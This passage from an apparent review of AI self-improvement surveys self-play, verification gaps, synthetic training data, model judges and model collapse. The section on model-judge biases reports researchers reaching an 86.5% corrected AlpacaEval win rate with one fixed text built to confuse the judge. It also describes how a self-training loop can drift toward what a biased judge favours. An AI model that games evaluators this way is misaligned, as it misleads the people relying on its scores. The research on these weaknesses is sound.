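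The successors from 2026 differ mainly in their evaluators. *Propose, Solve, Verify*, by Alex Wilf and colleagues, uses formal verification, in which a program must come with a proof that it meets its specification. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks, using rewards made up of parts that can be checked separately. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

*G-Zero* (2026) trains a model without a verifier. A proposer looks for questions that the model handles badly and writes hints for them, and the model then learns to answer as if it had the hints. Instead of checking answers, the method uses an internal measure of how difficult the question is and how much the hint helps. The paper claims that this allows the model to improve without human-supplied answers, but a hint can greatly change an answer without improving it.

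Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, start even earlier, with two models with random weights. The first writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program, and the second learns to predict their output. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second model's errors on natural data fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. This proof of concept shows that some patterns carry over from arbitrary programs to real data, but not that the method can compete with training on text.

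Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-play with language models collapses unless the training loop controls which problems enter the training data and ties the reward to something outside the model.

### The generation-verification gap

A model that checks its own answers can improve through the loop only while it is better at checking than at answering. In December 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues measured this with the generation-verification gap, which is the model's score after it filters its own answers minus its score without filtering.

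Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and its own check accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 correct and 20 wrong, so 67% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 50% of all the answers. The gap is 17 points. If the check accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, 50% of the accepted answers would be correct and the gap would be zero.

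If the check stayed this good, and each round of training raised the model's accuracy to match that of its filtered answers, accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. Song and colleagues found instead that the gap between filtered and unfiltered answers almost disappeared within two or three rounds. This is probably because filtering first removes the mistakes the model can recognise, leaving those its check accepts. The answers also became less varied.

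The gap also depended on the task and the model. With suitable ways of checking, models initially trained with more computing power had a larger gap relative to their room for improvement. Questions of fact showed little or no gap, because a model that has not learned a date cannot recognise the right one. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models checked them well enough to benefit.

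An outside verifier removes this limit because it can reject mistakes that the model would accept, but the model must still produce a correct attempt.

### Sharpening

Also in December 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues offered an explanation of how a model can improve without outside information. A model may assign some probability to a good answer but spread the rest over many worse ones. Training can concentrate the probability on answers that the model itself scores highly, a process they call sharpening. In their main example, an answer's score is the probability the model assigns to it.

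Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of two wrong answers 30%. One way to sharpen these probabilities is to square them and rescale them to add up to 100%. The correct answer rises to 47%, and to 61% if the step is repeated. If the correct answer instead starts at 30%, with the wrong ones at 40% and 30%, it falls to 26% and then 19%. Sharpening makes the model more consistent, but more accurate only where its most likely answer was already correct.

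Huang and colleagues proved that methods like rejection sampling need coverage, meaning the best answer must have a reasonable chance of appearing among the samples. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 attempts to find. Reinforcement learning can in theory do better by deliberately exploring unlikely answers.

Some gains from reinforcement learning look like sharpening of habits the model already had, even when the reward supposedly comes from an answer key. In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a maths version of the Qwen2.5 model with random rewards. Its score on a standard maths test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the 21-point gain must have come from existing habits, such as working problems out in code. Random rewards did little for models from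 other families. A gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a loop has taught the model anything new.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning to test whether the training adds abilities. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

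Training can raise this measure for small k and lower it for large k. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average for a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model averages 96%, while the trained one averages only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

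Yue and colleagues found this pattern across maths, programming and visual reasoning tasks. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. The original models could already produce most of the reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

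One objection is that pass@k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that some used valid reasoning. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large k. But another language model graded the reasoning, so the result depends on grades that may be wrong.

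Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in May 2025 that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded almost every time. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weakest, and did not grow on some maths tasks.

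These results are compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer training on varied problems can add abilities that the original model would not have shown in any practical number of attempts. The experiments used fairly small models, so it is still unclear how much new ability comes from the much longer training runs at leading AI companies.

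Improving reliability alone can also make new tasks possible. If a task takes 20 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A loop that only made individual steps more reliable would therefore produce more of the complete solutions that had been rare, and the next round could learn from them.

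## Training data and feedback written by models

A program can't check a cover letter or a summary of a novel the way it can check a sum. Models still write much of the training material for such tasks, and models often filter it for quality.

Language models learn in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, using far fewer examples. Developers now use synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, in both stages.

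### Instructions and answers

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. The usual remedy in 2022 was to pay people to write thousands of instructions and good answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write its own, starting from 175 tasks written by people:

1. GPT-3 sees eight instructions, six by people and two from earlier rounds, and writes new ones.
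2. For each new instruction, it writes an answer and, where necessary, an input such as a paragraph to edit.
3. A filter removes instructions whose wording is too close to existing ones, requests involving pictures, and answers that just repeat the input.
4. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the process repeats.

This produced 52,445 instructions. The filter does not check whether answers are correct, and when one of the researchers read a random sample of 200, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. A version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8.

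The gain was so large because the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. It probably already had much of the necessary ability and needed to learn the format, which even a wrong answer can demonstrate. In human ratings, the improvement almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions. When a later InstructGPT model rewrote the answers, the result improved by another 10%.

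*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, text-davinci-003, to write both the instructions and the answers. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and training Meta's LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, the resulting model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. The comparison used everyday requests such as writing emails, so it was a weak test of knowledge. The resulting model named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

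GPT-3 was fine-tuned on its own answers, and Alpaca on answers from a better model. A third method uses text written by people as the answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model reads a web page and writes an instruction that the page would answer well. It then selects the best pairs of instructions and answers for training. After two rounds, the resulting model scored higher on one leaderboard than every other LLaMA-based model that had not been trained on a stronger model's outputs.

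### Textbooks and rephrased web pages

Microsoft's phi models brought synthetic text into pre-training. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on 20,000 topics that the researchers selected. The only human-written part of its training data was 6 billion tokens of code.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) describes a more elaborate procedure, which produced 50 types of synthetic data, most of them starting from passages in web pages, books or code. Models turned the passages into exercises and discussions, then criticised and revised their drafts. For questions without a reliable answer, the team had a model answer several times and treated the most common answer as correct. They dropped questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers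 were entirely inconsistent.

The teacher was GPT-4o, and phi-4 overtook it on some tests.

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

The maths result is probably not due to leaked test questions, because phi-4 also did well on a competition held after the team collected its data. The low factual score is partly due to the model's size, since 14 billion weights can store fewer facts than a larger model can, and partly due to the training data. An experimental model trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points below phi-4's predecessor on trivia questions, although it did better on maths and code.

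Abdin and colleagues also found human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Still, adding synthetic maths problems to a later model's fine-tuning data improved its AIME results by 3–10%, according to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

Writing textbooks from scratch requires a capable model. It is cheaper to have a small model rephrase existing web pages, for example as questions and answers, so that the facts come from the page. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, found that simple summaries of web pages could match a well-known set of synthetic textbooks as training data. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from denser text rather than the larger model's knowledge.

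For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models at Meta to compare web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error rate 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was worse.

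Their web text was unfiltered, which left a lot of room for improvement. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered web collection that gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. Only one of eight rephrasing prompts from earlier work clearly beat it. Four new prompts, which turned pages into maths problems, tables, question lists or tutorials, gave scores between 14.3 and 15.3.

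In the same study, a generator with 1 billion weights produced data about as useful as one with 27 billion. The scores rose and fell by more than a point as the generator grew, so the smaller differences between prompts may also be noise. The small generator still depended partly on a stronger model, because Google had trained it to imitate a larger one.

Rephrasing a limited supply of text helps only up to a point. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 versions of each web page to train a much smaller student model. All 32 together were about 18 times as long as the original page. With them, the student did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and the gains were levelling off. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting written reasoning between them raised the 1.48 figure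 to 1.80.

### Building out a small corpus

A company that wants a model to learn its internal manuals may have very little text to train on. Models learn a fact more reliably when it appears in many contexts, as facts about linear algebra do in many textbooks and forum posts.

EntiGraph creates those contexts by having a model list the people, things and ideas in a document, then write about how they relate to one another in it. For an article on dentistry, the model might explain the connection between enamel and fluoride. Twenty listed items make 190 pairs, so even a short article can yield a varied set of passages. Yang (2026) describes how EntiGraph expanded 265 specialised books and articles that Llama 3 8B knew little about.

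Training on this text raised Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without access to the documents, from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could consult the documents, so training provided about 80% of the benefit of access. GPT-4 Turbo, a far stronger model, wrote the passages, but GPT-4 scored only about 51% without the documents. Llama scored higher than that after training, which means that much of what it learned came from the documents.

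### Distillation

Alpaca is an example of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than a single answer, but outsiders usually see only a model's text and have to train on that.

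DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, including the 600,000 reasoning samples used to train its own reasoning model, R1. It also trained one Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of on these samples, to see whether it could reach the same level.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
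| Qwen, 7 billion weights | R1's outputs | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | R1's outputs | 72.6% |
| R1, 671 billion weights | DeepSeek's full procedure | 79.8% |

A model trained on R1's outputs did better than the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, which was more than four times its size. R1 had already found solutions that the small models would rarely, if ever, have produced. But neither student model in the table matched R1, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote that further progress might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

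### Feedback from written principles

Models can also replace the people who judge which answers are better. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a two-stage method that uses a short list of written principles to make a model less harmful.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, up to four times. The rewritten answers become training data for a new model.

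In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model estimates which one better follows a principle. A preference model learns to predict these estimates and human judgements of helpfulness. Its score is then the reward for reinforcement learning.

Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections where earlier models had been evasive. The first rewrite removed most of the harmful content, and later rewrites made smaller improvements. Too much reinforcement learning produced stock phrases, such as assuring users that they were valued. The paper reports a single pass through the two stages and does not use the finished model as the judge for a second pass.

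Rewriting works well for removing harmful content because a model can often recognise it, but it is less reliable for improving accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

### A model that grades its own answers

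Self-Rewarding Language Models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University presented in January 2024, uses the same model as author and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,600 examples of grading. Each round then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed Llama model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
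3. The same model grades the answers out of five, following a written scoring guide.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

The team ran two such rounds. The table gives the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with a GPT-4 model as judge.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings when grading | Average answer length |
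|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| After round 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| After round 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

The model became slightly better at grading even though the rounds contained no new grading examples. In principle, better grading could produce better training data for the next round. But the answers also became more than twice as long, and the benchmark's judge was known to favour longer answers. The model improved only slightly in maths and logical reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that it was mainly making better use of its existing knowledge. They ran no further rounds and left open how far the loop could continue.

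In July 2024 Tianhao Wu and colleagues added a step in which the model also judges its own judgements, and limited the preference for long answers. Over four rounds, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length.

### Biases of model judges

Model judges agree with people often enough to be useful. In June 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, while the human raters agreed with one another in 81%. They also found errors that were not random:

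- **Order.** When they swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. An early Claude model managed 24%.
- **Length.** They padded answers by repeating points in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude fell for this in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
- **Familiar style.** Some judges seemed to favour their own answers, though the data were too limited to be sure. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own writing also rated it more highly.

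These figures are for old models, and newer judges may do better. Asking for each verdict twice, with the order of the answers reversed, deals with the bias from answer order. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer is sometimes better. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues showed that GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether they asked it for short or long answers. A statistical correction narrowed the range to 42–52%. Later that year, other researchers achieved a corrected win rate of 86.5% by submitting the same text in answer to every question. They had designed the text to confuse the judge.

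Chen and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to replace one overall grade with a series of yes-or-no questions so that people can see which answers led to a verdict.

A small bias matters more in a loop than in a single test. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If the judge picks the long answer in 60% of the pairs with one long and one short answer, 55% of all chosen answers will be long. If the next model learns that proportion and the process repeats, the share rises to 60% and then 65%. Each new model would score better with the judge, although its answers had not improved.

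### How much current training data is synthetic

Developers rarely publish the share of their training data that models generated, and the figure depends on how they count. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the tokens used in phi-4's pre-training, counting repeats, but only about 18% of the distinct tokens, because training went through the purely synthetic part almost 14 times. Neither figure includes the synthetic portion of its code data.

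Among later models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Arcee AI's Trinity Large have unusually informative documentation. Moonshot AI describes its methods for Kimi K2 but doesn't give the total amount of model-written training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic give no amounts.

| Model | Date | What the developer disclosed about pre-training or training data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | "Trillions" of synthetic tokens in a total of 36 trillion |
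| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Includes data generated inside Anthropic, no amount |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Rephrased knowledge and maths texts, no overall share |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Broad categories of sources, no synthetic share |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | More than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for a 17-trillion-token dataset |

*BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and xAI's Grok among the models whose developers have reported substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it. It does not give the share of training data that was rephrased, and its publisher sells this kind of data.

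A developer may not know how much of its training data was written by models. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately added synthetic data to the training data for its V3 base model, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The share of model-written data is probably higher in post-training. NVIDIA reported in 2024 that over 98% of the data it used to post-train Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the company's constitution, a much longer successor to the 2022 principles, to produce training data and rank answers for future versions of itself. Anthropic did not say how much data Claude produces this way.

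### Where the extra ability comes from

When a strong model teaches a weaker one, it passes on abilities it already has. This can be quick and cheap, as with Alpaca, but it does not explain how the strongest model improves. Qwen2.5 models wrote training text for Qwen3, which was meant to surpass them, so its additional ability had to come from a source other than its teachers.

A model trained only to copy its predecessor's answers will not improve on them. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, about 700 of 1,000 sampled answers will be correct, and a successor trained to reproduce all 1,000 will also be right about 70% of the time. To do better, the successor needs training data that is better than the first model's ordinary output or that adds information the first model lacks.

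Extra computation is one way a model can learn to outperform the model that generated its training data. A model can spend a long time on an answer, or produce many and take the most common, and its successor can learn to give the result directly. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search in this way. Filtering is another way, provided the judge is better at recognising good answers than the model is at writing them. Tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine bring in outside facts, as do documents, which is how EntiGraph's student could exceed its teacher's score. In a 2026 method that Chen and colleagues call on-policy self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same weights, but the teacher is also given extra information, such as a reference solution.

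Most experiments mix these sources with a stronger teacher. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o with the help of majority votes, code tests and human-written questions, but its report does not measure how much each contributed. Kim and colleagues used an outside model to rephrase text because a generator trained on their small dataset would have been too weak. They expect the gains to hold for a model that rephrases its own training data, given enough data and computation, but they did not train such a model.

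Yang describes a cleaner test, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. The team pre-trained a model from scratch, found pairs of related documents in its training data, and trained it to write the second document of a pair from the first. The model then wrote new documents, and the team pre-trained another model on these and the real ones. With the same amount of training computation, unlimited new real text would have improved on repeating the existing text, and adding the synthetic documents achieved 40% of that improvement.

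No stronger model wrote any of the text, although a small outside model helped match the documents. The gain came from relationships between documents that ordinary pre-training, which treats each document separately, had not fully used. Writing the new documents took extra computation. The result covers one round of the loop, and a second generator trained on the same documents would have fewer unused relationships to find.

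People still choose the topics, write the principles and decide what a good answer looks like. Chen and colleagues report that when one industrial team repeatedly retrained a model on new preferences, the model kept what it had learned, but the process did not accumulate knowledge about how to run the next round.

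## What many generations of model-made data do to a model

Most experiments with model-written training data run the loop for only a few rounds. If it runs longer, small errors in each model's output enter the next model's training data. When model output replaces real data generation after generation, the result is a loss of variety and accuracy called model collapse, which happens even to a model with only two numbers to learn.

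### A bell curve fitted to itself

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a mean and a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. We can fit one to n real measurements by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. We then draw n new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n values from their own mean. If the values come from a curve with variance σ², their average squared distance from the true mean is σ² in expectation. But the sample's own mean misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, and the fit loses exactly this amount:

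expected fitted variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it falls by 1% each generation, and about 37% of the original remains after 100 generations.

The median run does worse than the average, keeping only about 13% of the variance. The variance rises or falls by chance in each generation, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that such results are more informative about collapse than averages are.

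The fitted mean also moves randomly, because each generation adds sampling error. In the corrected version, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the movement of the mean causes this growth, and that the shrinking variance is a separate effect.

Rare kinds of data disappear first. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's documents is in a minority dialect, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those documents. The chance that none of the 1,000 is in the dialect is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the dialect from its predecessor's output. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

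Sampling is the main source of error in their account. The training procedure may also introduce errors, and so may a model that can't represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters.

### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a 64-token continuation of every 64-token block in the training set. They used these continuations as a new dataset of the same size to train the next generation. They ran each experiment five times.

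Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

In one setting, later generations saw no real articles. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means perplexity rose from 20 to 28, but that does not fit the starting value of 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper shows perplexity rising, partly recovering, and levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In the other setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly.

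The sample texts look worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The team penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition was the cause, but perplexity doubled.

Beam search may have sped up the decline. The models generated their text with this method, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling from the full range of possible ones, so the artificial data had less variety than the models could have produced.

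### Keeping the old data

New text on the web adds to the old text rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches, one that replaces the data in each generation and one that adds to it.

Their analysis of linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs, shows why the two have different results. The first model learns from n real examples with noise of variance σ². It then produces n new answers, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. If the new examples replace the old ones, the expected error after t generations is

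σ²d / (n − d − 1) × t.

If every generation keeps all the earlier examples, the error is

σ²d / (n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In generation i, the new examples make up only 1/i of the data. Their noise therefore shifts the weights by 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Keeping old data also makes the training set larger, so the team considered a third case, in which generation t trains on t × n new examples from the latest model alone. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

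| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

More synthetic data slows the growth in error but does not stop it if the number of samples grows too slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and concludes that the number of samples must keep growing to prevent collapse. It must grow faster if the estimates are biased.

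In this setting, keeping all the old data prevents collapse, but the model's error never falls below that of the first model. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This means even the "real" data was synthetic. The table shows the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories, where lower is better.

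| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, old data kept | Generation 4, data replaced | Generation 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, favouring its most probable tokens | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

In the first row, perplexity rises from about 6 to 18 over ten generations of replacement. In the second it reaches about 19,000, so the sampling method can matter more than the number of generations. When the smallest model trained on replaced data, but with a dataset that grew to the same size as the accumulated one, its loss in generation 4 was 2.18, still well above 1.82. The slight improvement when old data was kept may come from the extra training steps that a larger dataset required.

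A model that generates the shapes of molecules also stayed about as accurate over eight generations when the team kept the old data. The error of a model that generates faces rose slowly even with the old data. Details such as glasses became rare in the faces it produced, although it could still reconstruct them in photographs.

Whether such a result counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one experiment from 2023, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

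### The claim about 1% synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They also studied linear regression, but held the share of synthetic data fixed while the total amount of data grew. For large datasets, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers are systematically wrong. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. The paper counts this as collapse and warns that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause it.

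Suppose the synthetic data is very poor, with c² equal to the noise σ². If it makes up 1% of the data, the second term of the formula is 0.0001σ². The first term stays larger until there are 10,000 examples for every input, so the problem would be noticeable only with a very large dataset. If the share is 50%, the two terms are equal at just four examples per input.

The result also assumes that the synthetic data keeps the same systematic error however much of it there is. In the regression that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, the errors were random and partly averaged out. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that giving synthetic examples less weight removes the problem only if that weight approaches zero. Poor synthetic data harmed larger models more in many of their tests, but the theory predicts that beyond a certain size it can harm them less.

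Their language-model test supports only part of the theory. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on mixtures of simple stories and imitations written by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from adding more data. The researchers predicted that this improvement would eventually stop, but they did not observe it stopping.

Kang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering a single round, and found no such decline at foreseeable scales when they mixed rephrased web pages with real text. Textbook-style text often did harm, even when mixed with a large proportion of real text, in a pattern resembling what the theory predicts. A textbook written from scratch probably contains more of the generator's mistakes and omissions than a rephrased page does, but the study did not isolate the cause of the harm.

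### When mixing and filtering work

Later theory has narrowed the conditions for collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that total collapse is unavoidable when each model learns only from the last one, and gives limits on how much synthetic data a mixture can contain. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), by Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, extends the more hopeful result for accumulating data beyond linear regression. Under standard statistical assumptions, maximum likelihood avoids collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero. The number of examples per generation has to grow, but only very slowly. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases where those assumptions don't hold and a method that works well on real data collapses arbitrarily fast.

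A model can also learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In its example, one model learns only from another model that has reliable sources, and neither collapses. Models that receive data from an unstable source do collapse.

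Changing the training method may help too. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested a modified training loss on Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Each generation of the model learned from a new batch of real text and from older batches that earlier generations had rewritten. The modified loss reduced the decline in scores on tests of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

None of these approaches involves checking the quality of the synthetic data. In 2024 Yunzhen Feng and colleagues showed that even an imperfect check could prevent collapse in two tasks, matrix calculations and news summaries. The same year, Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeatedly training a model on the outputs people like best optimises it for their preferences.

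Selection raises average quality but reduces variety. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and an evaluator keeps the better half. The kept answers are 0.80 standard deviations better on average, but their variance is only 36% of the original. One round of selection removes about as much variance as 100 generations of plain copying with n = 100. If the next model learns a bell curve with the new mean and variance, a second round raises the average by another 0.48 standard deviations, measured on the original scale, and a third raises it by 0.29. The total gain cannot exceed about 2.0 unless something adds new variety.

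The evaluator's knowledge also limits the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that checking synthetic data improves the model at first, but the model then converges on what the evaluator knows. If the evaluator is biased, the early gains can reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore list model collapse among the failures caused by weak evaluators.

### How closely this resembles real training

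The most alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data. AI companies do not do this in pre-training. They filter their data, add to it and keep copies of the web from before ChatGPT. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third.

| Condition | Result | Resemblance to practice |
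|---|---|---|
| Each model learns only from the last | Variety disappears and errors accumulate | Poor for pre-training, closer for repeated post-training on new answers |
| Synthetic data joins the real data | Error usually stays bounded, but rare details can fade | Close to how the web grows |
| Each model trains on a fixed-size sample of that growing pool | Error appears to level off, without a general proof | Close when a company cannot train on everything |
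| A fixed share of the data has the same systematic errors | More data eventually stops helping | Plausible where filtering is weak |

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse in pre-training is unlikely. They calculate that in the simple model where each generation copies frequencies from a sample, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Two of the researchers, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers are not independent judgements.

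Rare cases can vanish much sooner, as the dialect did in the example above. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as the more realistic danger, and say that nobody knows how much will disappear or how quickly. An average score can hide the loss, because rare cases contribute little to the average. To detect it, a developer would have to test rare languages, unusual problems and minority viewpoints separately.

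Their assessment leaves out post-training, where many self-improvement loops operate. R-Zero, for instance, generates new questions and answers each round, which is closer to replacing data than accumulating it. Its models start with knowledge from pre-training, but the share of correct answers in its training data still fell from round to round.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

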